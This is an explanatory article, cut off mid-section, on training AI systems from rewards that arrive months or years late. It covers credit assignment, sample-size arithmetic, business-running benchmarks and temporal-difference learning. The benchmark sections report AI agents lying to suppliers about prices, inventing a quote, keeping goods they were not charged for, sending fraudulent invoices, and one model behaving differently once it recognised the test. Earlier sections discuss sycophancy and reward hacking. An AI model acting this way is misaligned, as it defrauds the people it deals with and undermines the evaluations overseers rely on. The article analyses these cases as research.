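# Training AI on rewards that arrive months or years late

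## What delayed rewards are and why they are hard to learn from

A delayed reward is a score that reaches a learning system long after the action it scores. Suppose a user asks an AI system whether to leave a steady accounting job for a start-up. The system recommends leaving, and the user clicks the thumbs-up within a minute. The quality of the advice depends on whether the start-up survives and whether the user can stand the work, which takes perhaps two years to find out. A company that wants to train its system on this conversation can use the click now or wait to see how the job turns out.

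People do bring such questions to chatbots. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, searched a sample of about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 for requests for personal guidance. It also tried to train its newer models out of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and measured half as much sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.7's relationship guidance as in Opus 4.6's. A reader can spot flattery in a transcript but can't see how the relationship went afterwards, and Anthropic lists how to measure good guidance among its open questions.

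### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning is trial and error carried out by a computer. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard set-up. A program, called the agent, takes actions in an environment and from time to time receives a number, called the reward. The agent picks its actions using a rule called the policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the first action to the outcome that counts. For the career adviser, the policy is the trained model and the action is its reply. The episode ends either at the click or two years later, depending on which outcome the company decides to score.

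The total that training tries to raise has a simple form:

Z = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … up to the last step.

Each R is the reward at one step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A learner that receives a reward finds out how well its attempt went, but not what the right answer was, as it would if it were corrected. In his memoir *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2019) points out that whoever gives the reward need not know the right action, or even what the agent did. He compares this to a film critic who grades a film without watching it, based on its effect on someone who did.

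### Approval and outcomes

Most chatbot training began with approval-based rewards, where a person judges the action itself, usually at once, or a model trained to imitate such judgements does. An outcome-based reward depends on what happens in the world afterwards. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on language models, dates the approval phase to 2022 and 2023, when developers trained a reward model on human preferences and then trained the chatbot to score well on it. Developers then started rewarding correct final answers, which taught models to reason at length through mathematics and code. An outcome-based reward need not be a late one, since a program can check a sum in well under a second. Success on such tasks is therefore weak evidence that models can learn from outcomes that take years, such as how someone's career turns out.

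Training on approval reinforces whatever wins approval, which may include replies that users later regret. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Claude conversations, found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline to exchanges with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them in ways they would regret. A preference model, which scores replies during training, also sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher, although its developers had trained it to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies. Such exchanges were a fairly small share of the total, and the ratings may simply mean that people like to defer. Even so, a thumbs-up records what users like at the time, and any regret comes later.

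*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison because it measures immediate and later effects in the same people. An AI that sought a relationship with its users made them feel more positive in the moment than one that avoided it, by about 2.5 percentage points. Over a month it had no discernible effect on their emotional health, with an estimate of 0.00 standard deviations and an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. That interval is narrow, so the study was large enough to detect a sizeable benefit. A company that trained on mood after each chat would therefore push its system towards relationship-seeking without measurably improving or harming users' emotional health, at least within a month.

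Outcomes are therefore appealing as a check, because flattery that wins clicks won't keep a start-up solvent. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, have argued for related reasons that rewards should come from the environment instead of human judgement. But rewarding outcomes has its own weakness. Barto warns that an agent can find unexpected and undesirable ways to make its environment deliver reward, and recalls the story of the monkey's paw, which grants wishes literally. Somebody still has to choose which outcomes to count. If the company scored its adviser on people's salaries after two years, a policy that sent everybody into well-paid jobs they hated would score highly.

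### Credit assignment

Even if the company chooses well and waits for a result, it still has to work out which of the system's actions caused it. This problem is called credit assignment, a name Barto traces to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. The standard example is a game like checkers, where a player makes many moves and learns only at the end whether they led to a win. Sutton wrote his doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), on this problem, with Barto as his supervisor. "Temporal" distinguishes it from the separate problem of how to divide credit among the internal parts of a neural network.

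Pignatelli and colleagues noticed that researchers agreed on the idea of credit assignment but measured it in a dozen different ways, so they proposed a common definition. Credit assignment is the problem of learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. A function K(c, a, g) gives the influence of action a, taken in context c, on reaching goal g. The learner doesn't know K, so it fits an approximation to the episodes it has. It has solved the problem when the approximation matches K for every context, action and goal. Delayed rewards make this harder because a learner that waits two years for each result will not have much experience to fit.

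A learner can behave well without having worked out which of its actions led to the reward. In an example that Pignatelli and colleagues use, an agent makes several choices in a row, and only the first determines whether it gets a reward. Any policy that gets the first choice right is as good as possible, whatever it does next. The later choices appear in every rewarded episode even though they contribute nothing to the reward.

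### Late, sparse, noisy, confounded

Four separate difficulties get in the way, and it is easy to run them together because real problems tend to have several at once.

An outcome may come long after the action that caused it, as when advice given to a user in 2026 leads to a result in 2028. Trial-and-error learning has relied on closeness in time from the beginning. Edward Thorndike's 1911 law of effect, which Barto calls the basic principle of the field, concerns actions "accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction". Pignatelli and colleagues write that most credit assignment methods still treat recency as a clue, so they strengthen the actions nearest the reward even when a much earlier one caused it. If the user is promoted in 2028, these methods would credit the cover letter tips given a week before, even if the promotion came from the 2026 advice.

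Some late outcomes are also never recorded. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, and then surveyed them again about a year later. Of 1,182 people, 439 (37%) took the second survey. People don't drop out at random, so the researchers had to correct statistically for who had left. A company waiting to see how its users' careers turned out would have the same kind of gap in its records, and it might well lose touch first with the users its advice had served worst.

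The outcome may be sparse: one score has to cover many actions. A user who consults the adviser sixty times while changing jobs produces sixty conversations and one career. Software agents already work under this condition. Zhang cites a set-up in which agents fixing bugs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (fragments of words) per task, and at the end of such a task comes a single verdict of success or failure. If the agent makes one bad move at turn 3 and dozens of good ones afterwards, the simplest training methods penalise all of them alike. As late as October 2026, *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) still described turning one final result into reliable credit for the steps before it as a central challenge. Sparse and late are easy to confuse, but a bug-fixing agent that finishes in ten minutes has a sparse reward and hardly any delay. A user who asks one question and reports back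 two years later is the reverse. (Pignatelli and colleagues reserve "sparse" for something stricter, namely tasks in which the outcome stays the same whatever the agent does, except in a few rare cases.)

Delayed rewards are also noisy because they depend partly on luck. If the start-up folds because its largest customer went bankrupt, sound advice gets a bad score. Pignatelli and colleagues add that as tasks approach the complexity of the real world, an agent's own actions account for a vanishingly small part of what happens. Averaging over more users reduces the error from luck, but the company needs four times as many users to halve it. Even that holds only if the users' luck is independent, and a recession would hit them all at once.

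Averaging does nothing for confounding, where a hidden common cause makes an action look responsible for an outcome it did not produce. Users with savings may get the advice to leave more often, and may also do better whatever they are told. Zhang gives a short proof of how bad this can get, and it carries over to the career adviser:

- Half the users have savings. The adviser can see this from a bank statement, but the company's log does not keep the statement.
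- The adviser tells everyone with savings to leave their job and everyone else to stay. They all follow the advice and they all do well.
- In one possible world, the people with savings would have failed had they stayed, and the others would have been fine either way. Leaving then raises the chance of success by one half, averaged over everybody.
- In another possible world, the people with savings would have been fine either way, and the others would have failed had they left. Leaving then lowers the chance of success by one half.

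The log is identical in both worlds, so even with a billion more entries the company could not learn even whether advice to leave helps or hurts. Zhang also proposes restoring the exact situation before the action, trying the alternative, and comparing average results. Developers can do this with an agent in a test environment they can reset, but nobody can return the user to their old job as it was in 2026. The company could instead choose at random which advice each user gets. This would deal with the confounding, but it would raise obvious objections when the advice is to quit a job.

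### Steps and calendar time

A reward can be delayed by many steps, meaning decisions, or by a long stretch of time, but the formula for total reward accounts only for the number of steps, which sets the power of γ. With γ at 0.99, a reward 700 steps away counts for less than a thousandth of its value even if all 700 steps take a second, while a reward one step away counts for 99% of its value even if that step lasts two years.

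A fast computer can run through simulated steps quickly. In the 1990s Robert Crites, a student of Barto, applied reinforcement learning to the control of four elevators in a ten-storey building. Each controller trained on 60,000 hours of simulated operation, nearly seven years, which took four days on a workstation of the time. In simulation the learned controllers beat the best existing methods that Barto's group knew of. Crites estimated that the system had more than 10²² possible states, but the problem was tractable because another research group had already written an elevator simulator and lent it to him. Crites took an unrelated job after finishing his doctorate, and it is unknown whether the controllers would have worked in a real building.

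To run two years of the accountant's life in a second, however, a simulator would have to accurately model the job market, the start-up's finances and how this particular person takes to the work. The policy would learn any errors in the simulator. Building one accurate enough to trust would require already knowing much of what the company hoped to find out by waiting, and testing it would require comparing it with real careers, whose outcomes arrive late.

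Having many users gives a company more data but does not shorten the wait for outcomes. A hundred thousand people using the system over the same two years provide a hundred thousand episodes, but only one learning round, meaning one cycle of acting, seeing the outcomes and updating the policy on them. Developers also replace their models much more often than every two years, so by the time the results came in, they would apply to a system that nobody was using any more.

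The practical question is therefore whether late outcomes can train an AI system, or at least correct it, or whether something quicker has to stand in for them. Possible substitutes include an early sign, a forecast and a simulated future. Each is a proxy, a measure that people use in place of the thing that matters. The thumbs-up was also a proxy, and a policy trained on a new one might learn to satisfy it just as the old policy learned to please the user. Hospitals, labour economists and streaming services have all faced versions of this problem.

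## How many episodes an AI learning to run a business would get

In June 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast about AI, asked, "How would we train an AI to build a business?" His Dwarkesh Podcast essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that there is no good way to do this with current training methods, even though running a business looks like a good candidate for outcome-based reward because flattery can't change a bank balance.

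Patel starts with a simpler task than running a business, which is operating a computer by clicking and typing. AI systems have improved at this more slowly than at writing code, even though it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from an online shop. He argues that the task also has to be "grindable", meaning that many copies of the agent can attempt it in parallel from an identical starting point. A developer teaching coding can give a thousand agents copies of the same unfinished program, but can't have them all practise the same checkout on Amazon, which would detect the bots and block them. Developers get round this by building replicas of popular websites, which currently takes a lot of labour.

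A business's customers are hard to replicate, so the agent has to deal with real ones, and the results may take months or years. A developer also can't rerun the same first year a thousand times with one decision changed to find out which decision mattered. Patel thinks this is so damaging because models learn very little from each example and therefore need a lot of repetition. He roughly estimates that they learn a millionth as efficiently during training as a person does.

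### Rounds and episodes

Suppose a company has two years to train an AI to run small online shops, and it counts a shop as a success if the shop is in profit after a set time. If each result took an hour to arrive, the company could fit in 17,520 learning rounds, one after another. A delay of a day would allow 730, and a delay of six months about 4.

The company can open many shops at once. If it opens 1,000 a day and waits 180 days for each result, the shops opened in the first 550 days all finish in time, giving 550,000 episodes.

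| Delay before each result | Successive learning rounds in two years | Finished episodes at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 17,520 | about 730,000 |
| 1 day | 730 | 729,000 |
| 30 days | 24 | 700,000 |
| 180 days | 4 | 550,000 |
| 1 year | 2 | 365,000 |

Lengthening the delay from one day to 180 days cuts the company's episodes by a quarter and its rounds by more than 99%.

Results arrive daily from day 180 onwards, so the company could do better by updating the policy every day. But an update on day 181 would first affect the results on day 361. If that update introduced a mistake, the company would open another 180,000 shops before seeing any sign of it. However often the company updates, it can only act, see the consequences and respond to them about four times in a row.

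Having few rounds matters more when skills build on each other. A company can test a whole list of pricing rules in a single round. But a shop that attracts no customers gets no complaints, so the policy has to learn to advertise before it can learn to handle refunds, and it has to handle refunds before it can learn what keeps customers coming back. Four rounds might not be enough to get far through that sequence.

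Patel mentions one system that does learn continuously from its users. Cursor's Tab model suggests edits to programmers and learns from which ones they accept, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. A company that collected results from 1,000 shops a day would need almost 1,100 years to reach 400 million. But accepting an edit takes only a moment, and Tab's reward is based on the programmer's approval.

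Developers can look for extra episodes elsewhere, for instance in forecasting questions whose answers are already known, or in simulated consequences.

### How many shops it takes to see a difference

Half a million episodes is still a lot of data, but what the company can learn from it depends on how large an effect it is looking for.

Suppose it compares two policies by giving each one to n shops, chosen at random, and that a proportion p of shops succeed. Even if the policies were equally good, luck would produce some gap between their success rates. The typical size of that gap, its standard error, is √(2p(1−p)/n). Statisticians usually want a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and catches a real difference 80% of the time. This requires the real difference, d, to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

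n ≈ 16p(1−p)/d² shops for each policy.

If half of all shops succeed, detecting a difference of one percentage point takes 40,000 shops per policy. The company could then compare about 13 policies with the 550,000 episodes it collects in two years. Because d is squared, detecting a difference of ten points takes only 400 shops per policy, so the company could compare well over a thousand policies. It can therefore easily identify a really bad way of running a shop from late outcomes, but refining a decent one is much harder. An agent makes thousands of decisions in the life of a shop, and most of them presumably change its chances by far less than a point. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a point would take 4 million shops per policy.

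### Shared shocks

The formula treats each shop's luck as independent. In reality shops go through the same recessions, like the career adviser's users, and they also share suppliers and advertising platforms. Let r be the correlation between the outcomes of any two shops, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always match. The effective sample size, which is the number of independent shops that would carry as much information, is then

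n/(1 + (n−1)r).

If r is 0.01, a correlation too weak to notice in any particular pair of shops, 10,000 shops provide about as much information as 99 independent ones. Opening more barely helps, because the formula approaches 1/r, or 100, as n grows. A million shops opened in the same conditions would still provide slightly less information than 100 independent ones.

This calculation is right for the overall success rate, but the company can compare two policies more precisely by assigning them at random to shops in the same market at the same time. A recession then lowers both groups' success rates, and most of its effect cancels out when the company subtracts one rate from the other.

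Part of the problem remains. Suppose one policy borrows money to buy stock while the other keeps cash in reserve. A recession would hurt the borrowers more, so its effect would not cancel out. If the two years of training were good years for business, the company would learn that borrowing pays, and more shops from the same two years would only make it more confident. It would have to wait for a recession to learn otherwise. The shops may also compete with each other. If half the florists in a city price aggressively, they may succeed by taking customers from the other half, and that advantage would disappear once every shop priced the same way.

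### One bit at the end

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord measures the scarcity of feedback by estimating how many bits of information a model receives for each token it produces in training. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Language models first go through pretraining, in which they predict the next token of existing text. There are perhaps 100,000 possible tokens, so learning which one comes next provides at most about 16 bits of information. Much of the text is predictable, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. In outcome-based training, the model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it learns whether its answer was right, which provides less than 1 bit for all 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that the longest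 tasks models could manage in 2025 took a million tokens or more per attempt, which means less than 1 bit per million tokens. The model then receives roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computing as it does in pretraining. He cites the writer Steve Newman, who points out that a model learning to manage month-long projects would get only one bit from each.

Each result supplies at most one bit, and only when success and failure are equally likely. If only one shop in twenty succeeds, most results are unsurprising, and the average result supplies about 0.29 bits.

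Ord cautions that his numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may fall short of the limit in pretraining too. A developer can also give partial credit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Some bits are also more useful than others, since it is nearly always worth knowing whether an attempt succeeded, but not the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web forum.

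One reply to Ord is that a single bit can change thousands of decisions at once, because when an episode succeeds, training makes every choice in it more likely. A pretrained model also starts with many sensible strategies, so the reward only needs to carry enough information to select one of them. Ten reliable bits are enough to pick one strategy out of 1,024. Patel suggests that getting little information per episode may even be an advantage, because training then changes only what is necessary and leaves the rest of the model's knowledge alone.

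In mathematics, where a correct answer is nearly always a sign of sound reasoning, this reply largely explains why models have learned so much from so little information. It helps less with shops because their results are an unreliable sign of good decisions. Suppose the company doesn't know whether a policy succeeds 49.5% or 50.5% of the time, and considers both equally likely. One finished shop supplies only about 0.00007 bits on that question, so the company would need about 14,000 shops to collect one bit. Training that strengthens every choice in a successful episode also strengthens the bad ones.

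Ord's estimate is about the cost of computing, which is separate from the delay in rewards. A company with enough money can generate more tokens, but that won't make a shop's customers come back sooner.

### Hoping that short tasks are enough

AI companies may not need to train on businesses. According to Patel, they are betting that a model that practises millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will acquire general skills, such as making progress on a vague goal for weeks despite errors and setbacks. Once it is running a particular shop, it can learn the details from its context window, the text it can take in at one time. People often say that new employees take six months to become useful. A large enough context window might hold a record of six months on the job, so the model could learn from it without further training. The companies would then need late outcomes only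 to check the result.

Patel regards this as an open question but is doubtful. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that models trained on short contexts may get worse when they have to handle long ones. As Patel partly admits, this is weak support, because the remark is about amounts of text and provides little evidence about whether skills carry over. Patel (2025) makes a better argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies pay for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, and they would have little reason to do this if they expected the models to learn such skills on the job. But they might do it anyway because teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers, but replies that most jobs depend on skills specific to one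 workplace.

When the AI company DeepMind trained agents on Atari video games, learning one game usually made it harder to learn another. This is one reason Ord suspects that outcome-based training still builds deep skill in the areas it covers but not much skill outside them. The comparison is loose because those agents, unlike today's language models, had not first been trained on a large part of the internet.

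The most widely quoted measure of progress on long tasks is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. When Ord wrote, METR estimated that the time horizon was doubling every seven months. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Feedback of one bit per attempt has evidently not held models back on METR's tasks. But these are largely software tasks, which developers can copy and check, so both Patel and the companies he criticises could have predicted the result.

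The 27 hours are the time a skilled person would need to do the work, so they don't show that models will soon cope with rewards that arrive after months. Finding a supplier and placing a first order might take a person three hours, and METR's scale would count that as a three-hour task even if it took a year to find out whether the supplier was dependable. If the trend continued, models would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in a little under two years. A model might then do a year's work in a few days, but the company would still have to wait six months to see whether the shop survived.

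Patel imagines a partial solution for the end of 2027. An AI would work alongside a user for a week, then get a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. After a thumbs-up, the company would train the underlying model to make the same predictions the AI was making at the end of the week, when it could draw on the whole week's experience. This would pass on what the AI had learned without needing to measure an outcome, and it would allow about 104 rounds in two years. But the thumbs-up would still only show the user's approval, though after a week of work, and the model would also learn any wrong conclusions the AI had drawn about the business.

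### Simulated vending machines

Several groups have put AI models in charge of businesses. They did not train the models on the results, so these trials show how far skills learned elsewhere carry over to running a business.

In the best-known test of AI running a business, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each of these jobs is simple, but a run took more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. Every model also had runs that went wrong, when it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. A full context window did not seem to be the cause.

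Petersson's company, Andon Labs, later made the simulation harsher in *Vending-Bench 2*, where a model starts with $500 and is scored only on its bank balance after one simulated year. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. By mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with an average of $16,484 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had $15,515, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). About a year earlier, the website Rude Vulture had called it remarkable that Gemini 3 Pro made over $5,000. Models are getting better at this, but Andon Labs has calculated that a good strategy could make roughly $63,000.

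The simulation is grindable in Patel's sense, but each run still takes time and money. A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output. At an illustrative 100 tokens a second, that would take 7 to 12 days, so a developer training on full runs could fit roughly 60 to 105 successive rounds into two years. A run also costs between $104 and $810 at public prices for the models in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). At those prices, 40,000 runs would cost $4 million to $32 million. The published scores are averages of five or six runs, which is enough to separate $15,515 from $8,000 but not to rank models that finished a few hundred dollars apart.

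Some of the profits came from dishonesty. In one run Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. In another run it invented a quote and the supplier matched it. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. A real business that did this might lose its suppliers or end up in court, possibly years later. Training on the bank balance after one year would reward the dishonesty unless the simulation imposed those consequences within the year.

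Claude Fable 5.2 had a different problem because it recognised the test. According to 新智元, it recalled details from the published description of Vending-Bench and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. It placed small orders, paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods and came twelfth with $9,628. Andon Labs thought its caution explained only part of the poor result. Still, if a model behaves differently because it thinks its customers are fake, its score doesn't reliably show how it would treat real ones.

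### Real shops

In mid-2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs launched Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop in a San Francisco office, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, struggled in the first phase. By August, AI agents managed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, while people did the physical work for a fee. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that Wall Street Journal reporters later talked one of these agents into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt. Dealing with simulated customers had not prepared it for reporters who were trying to get free snacks.

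Larger businesses have not gone well either. Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco whose AI manager, Luna, hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). In September 2026 a visiting journalist found no customers there, and the shop was losing money quickly. At a café in Stockholm, a Gemini model lost $6,000 before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. Nobody can rerun those months, so the loss alone can't show whether the model, the location or the season caused it.

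Andon Labs responds by making what it calls digital clones. It copies the state of a real business into a simulation and lets agents carry on from there. This supplies the identical starting points that Patel asks for. But everything after the copy is still simulated, so researchers can use a clone of the café to see what another model would have ordered, but they can only guess whether anyone in Stockholm would have bought it.

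Other trials have used real customers and stopped after about three days. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue, and nearly all had chosen to sleep most of the time. One, Qwen 3.8, had sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it never did. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices, but if anyone had paid, a reward based on money received would have counted the fraud as a success.

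Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, was a more careful attempt. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. All fifteen lost money. The details come from Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*:

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
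| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first without selling anything. Andon Labs said it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) adds that Andon Labs thought this conclusion was based more on pessimism than on data. Fable made nearly all the sales, mostly of same-day funeral programmes and energy reports for builders, but spent more on advertising than it earned.

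A company that used this ranking as a reward would get a result in just over three days and could fit about 227 rounds into two years, but it would be training its model not to open for business. Advertising costs money immediately and any repeat customers come later, so a longer trial might have put Fable ahead. It might equally have shown that Fable was wasting its money, and the only way to find out was to run the shops for longer.

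## How backgammon programs and language-model agents learn from a late result

A good backgammon player can tell that a move was bad before the game ends, because the position has already got worse. A computer can do this with a value function, a learned estimate of the total future reward to expect from a given situation. In backgammon, it estimates each side's chances of winning from a position. A program with a good value function can score a move immediately by comparing its chances before and after. This is the strongest technical answer to delayed rewards, and it has worked very well in board games.

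*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. For any position, the network estimated how likely each side was to win, and to win a "gammon", which counts double. On each turn the program considered every legal move, about 20 for a typical roll of the dice, and chose the one that led to the position it rated highest. The estimates were random at first, so both sides played randomly, and games often lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 to 60.

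One version of the network received only the number of checkers on each part of the board. After 200,000 games it reached a strong intermediate level, about equal to Tesauro's earlier program Neurogammon, which had learned from recorded expert games. Tesauro then added hand-designed inputs, such as the strength of a blockade, and the resulting program, TD-Gammon, was much stronger. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point.

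DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used a value function. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that the program played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. A larger version played 29 million games over 40 days. Earlier versions used a separate "value network" to predict the winner from each position, while AlphaGo Zero used one network to predict the winner and suggest moves (DeepMind, 2017). Before each move, the program looked ahead through 1,600 simulations, and its value estimates let it judge the positions it reached without playing them out to the end.

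### Learning from the next estimate

AlphaGo Zero trained its value function with Monte Carlo learning. After each game, it moved its estimate for every position in the game towards the actual result. TD-Gammon trained its value function with temporal-difference (TD) learning. It adjusted its estimate for each position towards its estimate for the next one, and used the actual result only at the end of the game.

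It may seem odd that a program can learn from its own guesses, but the reason follows from the definition of total reward. Let Zₜ be the total reward from step t onwards. It consists of the reward at that step plus the discounted total from the next step:

Zₜ = Rₜ + γZₜ₊₁.

The true value V(s) of a situation s is the average of this total over everything that might happen next. Taking the average of both sides gives

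V(s) = average of [R + γV(s′)],

where s′ is the situation that follows. Correct values therefore agree with each other from one step to the next. A learner's estimates usually don't, and the size of the disagreement on a particular step is the temporal-difference error:

δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s).

The learner then changes V(s) to V(s) + αδ, where the learning rate α is the fraction of the gap that it closes. Monte Carlo learning instead changes V(s) to V(s) + α(Z − V(s)), where Z is the total reward that followed.

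The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that a learner needs the whole episode to calculate Z, but can calculate R + γV(s′) at every step. Suppose that on Monday, an AI-run shop has an estimated 50% chance of success. On Tuesday it wins a large repeat order, and the estimate rises to 60%. The learner can raise its estimate for situations like Monday's straight away, months before anyone knows whether the shop succeeded. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the learner uses one estimate to improve another.

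A small example illustrates a drawback of bootstrapping. Every episode passes through five situations, A, B, C, D and E, in that order. The only reward is 1, received on leaving E. Rewards are not discounted, so the correct value of every situation is 1. Every estimate starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5.

| Method | Finished episodes | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
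| Monte Carlo | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Monte Carlo | 3 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Temporal-difference | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Temporal-difference | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Temporal-difference | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

Under Monte Carlo learning, the estimate for every situation moves halfway towards 1 in each episode. Under temporal-difference learning, the first episode changes only the estimate for E, because that estimate was still 0 when the learner left D. In the second episode, the estimate for E is 0.5 when the learner leaves D, so the estimate for D rises to 0.25. The reward's effect moves back one situation per episode and doesn't reach A until the fifth. The estimate for A takes 14 episodes to pass 0.875, which Monte Carlo learning reaches in three.

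As a compromise, TD-Gammon also corrected its estimates for earlier positions whenever its estimate changed from one position to the next, multiplying the correction by a factor λ for each step back. Setting λ to 0 gives the slow rows of the table, while at 1 the correction reaches the start of the game at full strength, as in Monte Carlo learning.

A learner can also store an episode and replay it. Replaying the first episode 14 times would raise A above 0.875 without any new experience. The slow learning in the table therefore requires more computing time, but a company with stored records need not wait longer once the first reward has arrived.

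### Luck and wrong estimates

The chain makes Monte Carlo learning look better than it usually is because nothing in the chain depends on luck. If a shop has a 50% chance of success, the correct estimate is 0.5, but the final result is either 0 or 1, so each result is off by 0.5. One day's news might typically move a good estimate by only 0.02. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore 0.25 for the final result and 0.0004 for the next day's estimate, a 625-fold difference. If the next day's estimates were already accurate, a learner could use them to work out today's value from far fewer shops.

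These later estimates may be inaccurate. Suppose the learner gives shops a 70% chance at the next stage when the true figure is 50%. It will then estimate a 70% chance for today's shops too, and repeating the calculation with a million shops won't fix the error until real results have corrected the later estimate. Monte Carlo learning is right on average but noisy (high variance), while temporal-difference learning is steadier but can be systematically wrong (biased).

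Long delays make both problems worse. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct its bias can grow exponentially with the number of steps of delay. The chain gives a hint of why. A's estimate first moves in the fifth episode, and only to 1/32, because the signal halves at every link. Later episodes soon make up for this because there is only one path and the learning rate is high, but correction is slower in harder tasks. Monte Carlo learning has to average over the different ways an episode might continue, and the number of situations that a late reward affects can also grow exponentially with the delay.

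They move the reward earlier by training a second network to predict an episode's total reward from what has happened so far. At each step, the learner receives the change in that prediction as its reward. Suppose a shop eventually succeeds, which is worth 1, and the network's predictions after the first five decisions are 0.2, 0.2, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. The decisions then receive 0.2, 0, 0.5, 0 and 0, and a final correction of 0.3 brings the total to 1. The third decision gets the most credit because it raised the prediction most. If the predictions are good enough, the expected later reward doesn't depend on the current action, so the learner only has to average the immediate rewards for each action.

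With this method, bad predictions can't change which policy is best, because the total reward for each episode stays the same. A wrong prediction can give credit to the wrong step and slow the learner down, but it can't make a failed shop worth more than a successful one.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tried this on three artificial tasks. In one, an agent could either run away from a bomb and collect small rewards immediately, or defuse it for a 50% chance of a large reward at the end. In another, only the first choice mattered, and later, unrelated rewards hid its effect. RUDDER learned in fewer episodes than the other methods on all three tasks, and its advantage over temporal-difference learning seemed to grow exponentially with the delay.

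The results on 52 Atari video games were more mixed. RUDDER finished with a higher average score than a standard method on 29 of them and a lower one on 23. It did much better on four games that the researchers picked out for their delayed rewards. In Bowling it scored 192 to the standard method's 56, and in Seaquest 4,770 to 1,616. The reward came 200 frames after the first relevant action in Bowling and 272 frames after it in Seaquest. An Atari console shows about 60 frames a second, so the longer delay lasts less than five seconds.

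RUDDER is meant for rewards that are many steps away, but it helps less when rewards take months to arrive, because its prediction network learns only from completed episodes. The researchers also warn that it has difficulty with extremely long sequences.

### When intermediate estimates save data

Temporal-difference learning can reduce the data a learner needs, rather than only trading one kind of error for another. Cheikhi and Russo (2023) show in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* that it does so when episodes that start differently pass through the same situations later.

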